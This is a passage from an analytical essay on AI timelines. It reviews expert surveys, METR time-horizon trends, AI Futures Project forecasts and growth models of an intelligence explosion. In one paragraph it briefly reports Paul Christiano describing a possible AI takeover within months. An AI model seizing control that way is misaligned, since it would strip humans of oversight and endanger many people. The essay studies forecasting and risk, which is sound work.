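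Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in the proof. A method for learning human behaviour only has to work on human behaviour, which is highly structured. A person's chess moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess. But the proof requires the method to work on examples from any source that a computer can sample efficiently. The same reasoning would imply that no machine can learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones, which is easy. The proof establishes only that some functions are easy to compute but too hard to learn, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

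One way to repair the proof would be to find a part of human behaviour that is as hard to learn as the worst cases. People can follow algorithms, for example, and some algorithms produce output that no learner can predict. Guerzhoy replies that people have little working memory and do long calculations on paper, so examples that include the written steps may be much easier to learn from. A repaired proof would also need an exact definition of "human-like", and would probably have to allow for learning methods whose built-in assumptions happen to suit the data, as those of some image-recognition networks do. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that machines can learn human behaviour. His reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the original theorem.

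In his taxonomy, Guerzhoy adds an argument from physics. Physical processes on earth produced people. If producing such beings were computationally intractable, then either something exponentially unlikely happened here, or P = NP, the widely doubted claim that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. This is a good reason to doubt intractability, although people may still have arisen by luck.

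The proof as it stands seems to fail because of this gap, so feasibility remains an open question. Even a sound version would apply only to learning from examples of behaviour, not to brain emulation. Neither side's mathematics gives a date, because complexity theory describes how the work grows as problems get larger, and a tractable problem can still take a thousand years to solve.

### Sixty years without an intelligence explosion

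El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argues that the absence of an intelligence explosion in the sixty years since Good described one requires us to be more sceptical about catastrophe in the near term. He writes that by November 2025 no system had kept improving itself without people, self-improvement experiments had levelled off after a cycle or two, and human researchers had thought of every major advance in design.

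His charts add little to this. One shows steady progress, but he calculated the line from the growth of computing power using a fixed formula, so it could not have shown an acceleration caused by better software. The other compares annual research spending, which rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, with annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. The gains fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, but gains on any exam have to shrink as models approach the maximum score.

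The absence of an event counts against a theory only to the extent that the theory gave reason to expect it. Good's intelligence explosion begins when machines become better than people at designing machines. Until then, people who believe in the explosion and people who don't should both expect not to see one, so its absence favours neither view.

The record of past forecasts gives reason to doubt particular dates. Chalmers lists several forecasts, including Good's that an ultraintelligent machine would exist by 2000. Yudkowsky once predicted a singularity by 2021 but later dropped that estimate. Other forecasts, such as Kurzweil's of human-level AI by 2030, are for dates that have not yet arrived. Chalmers accepts that missed predictions should change people's beliefs significantly, since many of them looked reasonable at the time.

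A simple calculation shows how much they should change. Suppose that every year has the same unknown chance of starting an explosion, and imagine two people in 1965. An enthusiast considers every chance from 0 to 1 equally likely. A sceptic considers higher chances less likely, with an average of one in 300. After n years without an explosion, the probability of one in the next m years is m/(b + n + m), where b is 1 for the enthusiast and 299 for the sceptic.

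| | Next 10 years, seen from 1965 | Next 10 years, after 60 empty years | Next 100 years, seen from 1965 | Next 100 years, after 60 empty years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiast | 91% | 14% | 99% | 62% |
| Sceptic | 3.2% | 2.7% | 25% | 22% |

After sixty years without success, the enthusiast's forecast for the coming decade falls sharply. The forecast for a century falls less, and the sceptic's forecasts hardly change. None of these percentages is a serious prediction, because they assume the same chance of success every year. The chance depends on how capable the machines are and how hard people are trying.

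The sources disagree about how much effort has gone into building general intelligence. El Louadi describes six decades of concerted work and hundreds of billions of dollars spent explicitly to bring about an intelligence explosion. Voss and Jovanović (2023), in *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*, argue that almost everybody in the field worked on narrow systems during those decades and that focused work on general intelligence was poorly funded. Voss works for an AI company and may have an interest in saying so. But if they are even half right, people barely attempted general intelligence in many of those sixty years. It would be stronger evidence against an explosion if machines did most AI research for several years and progress still failed to accelerate.

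### Hofstadter, and the step from "not soon" to "no concern"

Douglas Hofstadter, who organised the 2000 symposium, changed his mind about when machines might rival human intelligence, and about much else, but not about whether they could. In an interview with Amy Jo Kim, *Doug Hofstadter*, posted in June 2023, he said he had seen no reason in principle why computers could not do so. But he grew up with machines that failed at the slightest typing error, and he expected that nothing would come remotely close to a human mind for hundreds of years, so he wasn't worried.

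Then programs beat the best players at chess and Go, translated between languages, and began to answer hard questions and write poetry. By 2023 part of him expected machines to eclipse humanity within five years, part of him said twenty, and part of him had no idea. He also told Kim that the mind might be less impenetrably complex than he had believed when he wrote his books about it. He was particularly surprised that deep thinking could come from networks whose signals travel in only one direction. That description is incomplete, because a language model takes each word it has produced as input for the next, but his broader surprise at what the systems could do doesn't depend on it.

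Hofstadter found it traumatic that some of his core beliefs about the world were collapsing, but he still believed that thought comes only from the brain's physical hardware. He had also held his view of the stakes for years. Slashdot's *Douglas Hofstadter Looks At the Future* (2008) quotes him as saying that Kurzweil's future "would spell the end of human life". The change in his views was less sudden than it looked. According to the forum post *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he had been expressing similar worries in private since at least 2014, while other people were still citing his public criticism of language models.

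For years, Hofstadter thought that the outcome would be terrible but too far away to worry about. This is partly reasonable, because people have limited attention and those who live closer to an event will know more about it. But the reasoning works only if the date is reliable and preparation takes less time than the warning allows. Hofstadter based his date on an impression of how hard the problem was, and within a few decades the expected wait had shrunk by most of the centuries he had counted on. "Not soon" can also mean very different things. In 2010 Chalmers did not expect human-level AI within thirty years, but he still thought it more likely than not before 2100, within the lifetime of many children already born.

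Hofstadter's main fear in 2023 was the pace. He told Kim that if machines took over from people across hundreds of years, "that might be okay". But his new dates deserve no more trust than his old one, because learning that a problem is easier than it looked doesn't show how much of it is left. He admitted he had no way of knowing what he meant by "soon".

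## Forecasts of when machines will match people

Forecasters have three main ways to estimate when machines will match people. An expert survey measures what people in a field believe, however much or little they have thought about it. Trend extrapolation measures how fast some quantity has been growing and calculates when it would reach a chosen level. In structured judgement, a forecaster weighs trends, models and arguments and gives a probability for each date. The methods aren't independent, because most judgements start from a trend, and the experts who answer surveys have often seen the same graphs as the forecasters.

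### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group, has run the longest series of expert surveys, with rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It invites researchers who have recently published in leading AI conferences and journals. The questions barely change between rounds (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023), so the answers from different years are comparable.

One question is about human-level machine intelligence, the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another is about full automation of labour, the point at which machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply. Both are about what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. Each respondent gives either the years by which the chance reaches 10%, 50% and 90%, or the chances for three given years. The survey team fits a smooth curve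 to each person's answers and averages the curves. The 50% date is the year when the average curve reaches 50%.

| Survey | Respondents | 50% date, human-level machine intelligence | 50% date, full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | around 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The 2023 results appeared in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). AI Impacts didn't publish the 2024 round until September 2026, when the answers were more than 18 months old. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business outlet Portfolio, gives the 2024 round's results and method. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, and about 10% of the recipients replied. Researchers at the companies building the most capable models were probably underrepresented, because those companies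 now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its list. The forecasts may also be biased towards early dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that a survey of AI researchers may contain too many people who are optimistic about their own field.

### Every task or every job

Every job consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every job too. Full automation of labour should therefore be feasible no later than human-level machine intelligence. Yet in 2023 the researchers forecast that it would become feasible 69 years after human-level machine intelligence, and in 2024 the gap was still 56 years.

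AI Impacts puts the two questions to different people, so the gap does not mean that any individual was inconsistent. According to *ai impacts 2023 expert survey on progress in ai*, 774 people gave the answers behind the 2116 figure. Before answering, they had estimated when machines could do particular jobs, such as driving a truck or performing surgery, and had named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about such a hard job first may have led them to give later dates. The word "task" may have the opposite effect if it makes people think of short exercises with a clear right answer, which machines already do well. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so large.

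People asked how likely a milestone is by a given year also tend to put it later than people asked for the year when it will reach a given probability. The AI Futures Project, a small group that builds forecasting models, takes these effects as a sign that most experts haven't thought much about the question. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the answers about tasks and occupations into a single estimate. Averaging the two incompatible answers gives a convenient number but doesn't show which group understood the question better.

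The gap matters less to somebody planning the next five years, since the 2023 respondents gave human-level machine intelligence only a 10% chance by 2027 and full automation of labour only a 10% chance by 2037. It matters a great deal over a hundred years. If machines can do everything by 2042, firms have 84 years to build and install them before 2126. If machines can't do every job until 2098, firms have only 28 years, and the chance of reaching that point by 2098 is no better than even. The survey therefore supports both the view that machines will probably do most work within a century and the view that this could easily take longer.

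Definitions also differ between surveys. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports answers collected in 2012 and 2013, when experts gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. The machine only had to carry out most human professions as well as a typical person. The AI Impacts respondents of 2024 gave about the same date for a much harder milestone. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a small poll from October 2026 in which 22% of 103 researchers said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) already existed. The poll defined AGI as a system that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks.

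### Panels, platforms and individual judgement

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting world events). Its survey of April and May 2026 used a demanding definition of AGI, a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a median date of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

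These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The median panellist gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before then that AGI exists, which leaves about a 20% chance that nothing meets the definition this century. Multiplying the 80% by the 50% conditional chance of AGI by 2050 gives an overall chance of roughly 40%, so the date when the overall chance reaches 50% is later than 2050. The 40% is approximate because medians of separate questions don't strictly multiply.

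In July 2026, forecasts were earlier on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts and build up a record. About 1,800 forecasters expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028, and about 1,900 expected the "first general AI system" in October 2032. The second question requires a system to assemble a complicated model car using a robot and to pass tests of conversation, knowledge and programming. A system could pass all of these tests and still be unable to run a hospital ward.

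FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* plots how the medians of 14 forecasters and Metaculus have changed, on a scale that runs only from 2026 to 2046. It covers forecasters who had published at least two precise dates, so it may underrepresent people who expect AGI in 2090, since they have little reason to keep publishing updates.

People inside AI companies expect faster progress than the public does. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found in *The AI expectations gap* that 91% of staff at Anthropic, the company behind Claude, thought AI was likely to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. Over half the staff, but only 5% of American workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then. Staff see new models earlier than other people, but their jobs are also closer to what the models do best,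 so their expectations may be accurate for their own work but not for other people's.

In *My AI Opinions*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander uses structured judgement to forecast AGI, which he defines as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. The trend in the length of tasks that models can complete suggests a date near the early end of this range, and AGI could arrive earlier still if AI speeds up AI research. It could arrive later if computing power is scarce or if models have difficulty learning continuously on the job. Part of the remaining 25% is for the possibility that he is "fundamentally wrong about everything", which a trend extrapolation leaves out unless the forecaster adds it.

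### METR's time horizon

The trend that Alexander has in mind comes from METR. It assembles tasks that range from a few seconds to many hours of work, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times skilled people doing them. Each model then attempts the tasks, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, and b measures how sharply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. Task length is the time a person needs, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes. For a model with b = 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% one.

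| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The values up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). A later correction lowered recent values by up to a fifth. In that edition, the time horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months since 2019.

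In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its existing tasks. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails, but it has few that are long enough. When a model completes nearly every task, many different curves fit its results about equally well.

The tasks also differ from most jobs because they have clear instructions, a computer can usually score the result, and the model rarely has to deal with a colleague who changes the plan. Results on them are weak evidence of how well a model would do in law or nursing. A 50% chance of success is enough for a program that an engineer will check, but not for one that controls a power station.

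*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) followed a different trend, using more than 6,000 text-based tasks from ordinary occupations. Experienced workers judged the results in over 60,000 evaluations, counting a result as a success if its quality was minimally sufficient. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, success rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, models will complete most such tasks with 88% to 97% success by 2030. The study included only tasks that a language model could attempt. It covers a broader range of office work than METR's suite, but does not cover jobs in which text is a small part of the work.

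### From sixteen hours to a working year

Simple arithmetic can turn the time horizon into a date. If a machine matches people once it can complete a single project that takes a person a 2,000-hour working year, and the horizon in March 2026 was exactly 16 hours, then the horizon has to grow 125-fold, which takes about seven doublings.

| Doubling time | Time for seven doublings | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
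| 89 days | 20 months | November 2027 |
| 4 months | 28 months | July 2028 |
| 7 months | 49 months | April 2030 |

The calculation assumes that the doubling time stays constant. Progress could slow, because chips, electricity and investment may not keep growing as fast as they have, or it could speed up as AI helps with research. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) also argues that the horizon must eventually rise faster than any exponential, because a machine that outperforms people on tasks of every length has an infinite horizon. The calculation also assumes that software tasks represent all intellectual work and that a 50% success rate is good enough. Requiring 80% success would add two doublings when b = 1, or between 6 and 14 months.

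The choice of a working year is also a guess. Most people never do a year-long project alone, but they do learn from last year's mistakes, which METR's tasks don't test. If a machine needed a horizon as long as a 40-year career, that would take about five more doublings, and the trend would reach it by about 2033 even at the slowest of the three rates.

The seven doublings would take a hundred years only if each took more than 14 years. A moderate slowdown would not be enough, so a sceptic of the one-century timeline has to argue that the trend will stop or that it measures the wrong thing.

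### How the AI Futures Project's dates moved

The AI Futures Project became known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. Its authors expected events to be slower. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained that the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his median for the intelligence explosion to 2028 during the writing. Other authors had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s.

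The group forecasts several milestones. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for coding. With a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), a company that could keep either its AI researchers or the best human ones, but not both, would keep the AIs. A top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as leading human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It comes closest to machines matching people at nearly all intellectual work, and the group expects it after the other two.

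| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Eli Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

In December 2025 the group released a new model that put full automation of coding three to five years later than its old one, mainly because the group now expected less help from AI before that point. Lifland set his own median later than the model's to allow for undiscovered mistakes and shortages of training data. He also gave a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would come after 2085.

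By April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had reversed much of this lengthening. METR's newer measurements showed time horizons growing faster, and the two forecasters cut their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he required of an Automated Coder from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That judgement reduced the growth still needed by more than one and a half doublings, independently of the measured trend.

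In their August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added methods that don't depend on time horizons. They acknowledged that nobody knew which horizon corresponded to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one did. Their preferred alternative uses the factor by which AI speeds up coding. Kokotajlo put this factor at 2 and thought an Automated Coder would need 20. The model assumes that the part of the factor above 1 grows exponentially, so it has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings. With a doubling every five months, an Automated Coder arrives in May 2028. Time horizons, coding speed and company revenue gave similar dates, which the forecasters found mildly encouraging. But they chose many of the inputs by judgement, and Kokotajlo lengthened his doubling time partly in deference to colleagues.

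*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) reported that all of the group's forecasters expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed progress a lot. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. The largest single influence on these forecasts was a METR report estimating that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the forecasting model had put the chance of a speed-up that large below 4%.

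The group's simpler extrapolations put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Its full model gave a median of February 2027 once the group discarded every simulation that did not match METR's estimate. Much of this evidence concerns one company, and some of it consists of employees' estimates of their own speed-up, so the methods could all be wrong together. The group published quickly because it thought the matter urgent, and it could not firmly explain why its model had missed the acceleration. It also had to raise its estimate of the help from AI, which it had lowered in December 2025.

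The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board and was speaking for himself, gave similar warnings in November. Mother Jones quotes him as seeing a reasonable chance of a world in which, within six months, a disaster kills very large numbers of people or somebody overthrows the government. In talks and a long interview, he also described a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, according to thezvi in *Quickly, There's No Time*. These statements are about danger, and such a disaster might not require machines that match people at everything.

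The blogger Zvi agreed that forecast dates should move earlier but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%. He thought some people were overreacting, and pointed out that small differences in an accelerating process can change the dates a lot. Mother Jones noted that Anthropic had redacted the most important data behind METR's estimate, and that OpenAI found only a small increase in its own rate of progress. Most people who worry about extreme risks still placed them a few years away.

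### Forecasts that have come due

Early predictions of human-level AI were often far too early. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. Machines still could not do so 41 years after that deadline passed in 1985. Simon and Allen Newell had also predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39.

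The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge said in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He was right that it would not arrive before 2005, and 2030 has not yet passed. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, each predicted AGI in the late 2020s, which many forecasters now find plausible. But Kurzweil expected computing to become cheaper faster than it did. In 1999 he predicted that a $1,000 computer would match one human brain by 2019, at about 2 × 10^16 operations a second. A graphics card at roughly that price in 2019 performed between 10^13 and 10^14, depending on the precision of the arithmetic.

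In 1988 Hans Moravec predicted that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he revised the date to 2040. In a 2000 talk at Stanford, he gave a timetable for the minds of general-purpose robots: roughly lizard-like around 2010, mouse-like around 2020, monkey-like around 2030 and human-like around 2040. Robots fell behind almost at once. In 2020 most household robots vacuumed floors or mowed lawns, and none could handle an unfamiliar kitchen as a mouse can. But language models were writing essays and computer programs by 2023, although Moravec had placed human-like reasoning in the final stage. His dates were too early for physical skills and may have been too late for reasoning, so a single error in years would summarize his forecast poorly.

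Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress, at least on tests. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts, including his own, with 18 months of results. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. Superforecasters underestimated progress most, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected AI to score 33% on a difficult programming benchmark by the end of 2030, but GPT-5.2 achieved that score soon after the survey closed.

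The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. The median researcher in AI Impacts' 2024 survey expected AI to first solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians may need several years to validate the result. In November an Anthropic mathematician claimed to have used Claude to prove another, the Riemann hypothesis. In *AI #196*, thezvi reports that Anthropic has a version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

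The same forecasters did better on the economy. Todd and most others expected no large effects on employment or total output by late 2026, and there were none. Even *AI 2027* has a mixed record. Its authors estimated in August 2026 that events were moving 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. Second Thoughts, a sceptical newsletter, had objected to an earlier estimate of 65% because it averaged very different measures. That estimate mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction, while research had sped up by only 17% as much as the scenario predicted. The November reports have made the 17% figure less certain, but the objection still holds.

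The errors in opposite directions don't cancel out, because they concern different things. Simon and the young Moravec set too early a date for machines that could do everything, while scores on particular tests rose sooner than Todd and the panels predicted. A forecaster who learns that test scores rose faster than expected should expect machines to match people sooner, but not by the same amount, since high scores have so far changed the economy very little. AI Impacts' respondents have given an earlier date for human-level machine intelligence in every round, and the date moved by about 18 years between 2022 and 2024. If they can predict that they will give an earlier date again in the next round, they should already have given one.

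Whether machines match people within a century depends more on the size of the forecasting errors than on their direction. Simon's forecast has missed by 41 years so far. If the researchers' date of 2042 is too early by the same amount, machines would match people in 2083, 43 years before the century ends in 2126. The same delay would move the full-automation date from 2098 to 2139, after the century ends.

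## How fast machines could improve once they do the research

Forecasts of when machine intelligence will arrive mostly extend trends that human researchers produced. Those trends may no longer hold once machines do the research. The statistician I. J. Good gave the reason when he predicted an intelligence explosion. He called a machine ultraintelligent if it could far surpass every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and its successors could do the same. He thought that people would then never need to invent anything again. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

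Good's argument doesn't show how fast machines would improve, though an article in Gizmodo describes it as "a simple and elegant proof". If each machine took thirty years to design a successor 1% better than itself, that would fit his reasoning, and the total improvement after a century would be about 3%.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom modelled the speed at which a system's intelligence grows as the effort that people and machines put into improving it, divided by the difficulty of improving it. The forum post *Superintelligence 6* summarises his three classes of takeoff. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Only a slow takeoff could last more than a hundred years.

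A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* found Bostrom's case for the faster classes weak. Part of it relied on unused hardware and training material, which can speed up progress only once and which developers have probably used up already. The rest relied on effort growing enormously, first as more people joined the work and later as the machine did. Effort and difficulty can both rise as the machine improves, so predicting speed from their ratio requires specifying how fast each rises.

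### One insight or many improvements

In late 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson argued about takeoff for several weeks on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights into how minds work would matter most, and he pointed to human evolution for support. Our brains are about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and follow much the same plan, yet only humans have built cities and spacecraft. If a small change in design can make that much difference, a single project that found the right change might leave the rest of the world behind very quickly.

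Hanson replied that innovation rarely works this way. Most progress comes from many modest improvements, which firms copy, buy and combine, so a leader's advantage usually stays small. He expected minds to need a large stock of accumulated knowledge and tools as well as a clever design. One of his examples was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, whose laboratory set out in the 1960s to build tools that would help it build better tools. The laboratory produced some remarkable tools but never gained a large lead over its competitors.

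Bostrom later gave a version of Yudkowsky's view. If a single missing insight delays human-level AI for a long time, everything else will be ready when somebody finds it, and the machine may jump from below human level to far above it. Holland's missing theory, in the late-arrival history imagined earlier, would be such an insight. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* calls the idea grossly implausible because AI has advanced steadily over sixty years and human intelligence has many parts.

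Evidence from language models partly supports both Yudkowsky and Hanson. In work cited in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026), Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained old designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for an efficiency gain of about 6,900 times between 2012 and 2023. Changes that help more as models get larger contributed a factor of 2,700, and everything else together contributed a factor of only 2.6. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is one of the changes that help more in larger models. So a few ideas mattered a great deal, as Yudkowsky expected. But their inventors published them, competitors copied them, and they became valuable only as companies bought more chips, which is closer to Hanson's picture.

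The two men disagreed mostly about how far one project could get ahead of the others. A whole industry that shares its improvements could still go through a takeoff within a few years.

### A growth equation for research

Recent models mostly ignore who makes each improvement and add all the improvements together. They use an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe technological progress in general:

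dA/dt = c · A^(1−b) · R^l

Here A is software efficiency, the amount of useful work a given set of chips can do. R is research effort, roughly the number of researchers, and c is a constant. The exponent l reflects the loss from working in parallel. If l is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers raises the rate of progress by only 62%, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent b measures how much harder new ideas become to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, c · R^l / A^b. If b is 1, a fixed staff achieves half the percentage gain per year once the software is twice as good.

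Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so R = kA for some constant k, and the growth rate becomes c · k^l · A^(l−b). Each time A doubles, the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(l−b), so the next doubling takes 2^(b−l) times as long as the last. The returns to research are r = l/b. Successive doublings get faster if r is above 1, take the same time if r equals 1, and get slower if r is below 1.

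As an example, take b = 1 and a first doubling of four months, which is close to the recent pace of software progress.

| r | Tenth doubling alone | First ten doublings | First thirty doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 5 weeks | 23 months | 30 months |
| 1 | 4 months | 40 months | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 14 months | 81 months | 141 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. The difference between these rows matters greatly to anyone who has to prepare. A government that needs three years to pass and enforce a law would be a year late at r = 1.2, four months early at r = 1, and almost four years early at r = 0.8. Over a century the difference is small, because ten doublings that began in 2060 would finish by 2067 in all three cases.

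This conclusion requires r to stay constant and software improvement to have no limit. It also depends on the number of doublings. At r = 0.8, thirty doublings, a billionfold improvement, would not fit into a century. With the other assumptions unchanged, ten doublings would fit unless r were below about 0.23.

At r = 1.2, the equation makes the software infinitely efficient after 31 months. This is physically impossible, so the equation must stop applying before then. When r is below 1, the software keeps improving without limit, but at an ever lower rate. In Chalmers's example, by contrast, each gain is half the previous one, and the total gain levels off at 21%.

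A thousandfold gain in efficiency is also different from a thousandfold gain in intelligence. The model increases the number of researchers but not their quality, so the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord calls it a model of an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He considers it something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI smarter and would presumably do so whenever that helped more.

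### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of a field's software efficiency by the growth rate of its research effort over the same period. If both double every year, r is 1. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, published two of the best-known estimates in 2025. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared several areas of software and put r between 1 and 4. Davidson and Thomas Houlden then gave a central value of 1.2, based on computer vision. Tadepalli compares these with estimates by Ege Erdil and colleagues and by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, and adds one of his own.

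| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | none given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

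Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges include values on both sides of it.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) work out what such figures would mean. The paper's more than twenty authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They also include Davidson and Eth, so the paper isn't independent of Forethought's work. Averaging Ho and Whitfill's results for three fields gives l = 1.40 and b = 1.01. With these values, each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, the pace of progress rises tenfold within about 17 months, so a year's worth of today's progress then takes about five weeks.

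The value of l in this calculation is hard to believe because it is above 1, which means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. People who work in parallel usually get in each other's way, and both Ord and Tadepalli assume that l is at most 1. With l = 1 and b = 1.01, r would be 0.99 and progress would not accelerate. Fitting the data again with l capped at 1 would probably change b too, so 0.99 is no better an estimate of r, but the tenfold speed-up depends on a doubtful value of l.

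The data behind it are also thin. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in a field, which misses anyone in a neighbouring field whose ideas were useful. Compute also grew rapidly over the same years, so, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, some of the gains credited to better software may have come from more chips. In that case, r would be lower once the supply of chips stopped growing. Other omissions tend to make the estimates too low. Most leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training, and they treat a large number of mediocre researchers as equal to one brilliant one. If brilliance matters more than numbers, making AI smarter would add more to research than these estimates imply.

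The number of AI systems that can work as researchers depends on the cost of running a trained model, but most estimates use the cost of training one. Chan and colleagues cite running costs that fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year for a given level of performance, depending on the task. Part of the fall came from cheaper chips.

The lowest figure comes from the Gundlach experiments. If one counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale, efficiency grew by about 9% a year, and dividing this by Tadepalli's growth rate for research staff gives an r of about 0.1. Ten doublings would then take nearly two centuries, even if the first still took four months. This is the only published measurement that would rule out a takeoff within the century, and it applies only if compute stays fixed. Over several decades companies would presumably build more chips, and the improvements that depend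 on scale would raise efficiency again.

Nobody has tested these models against a real takeoff. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* calls for independent groups to challenge the models' assumptions and compare their predictions with events, as happens with climate models.

### Compute for experiments

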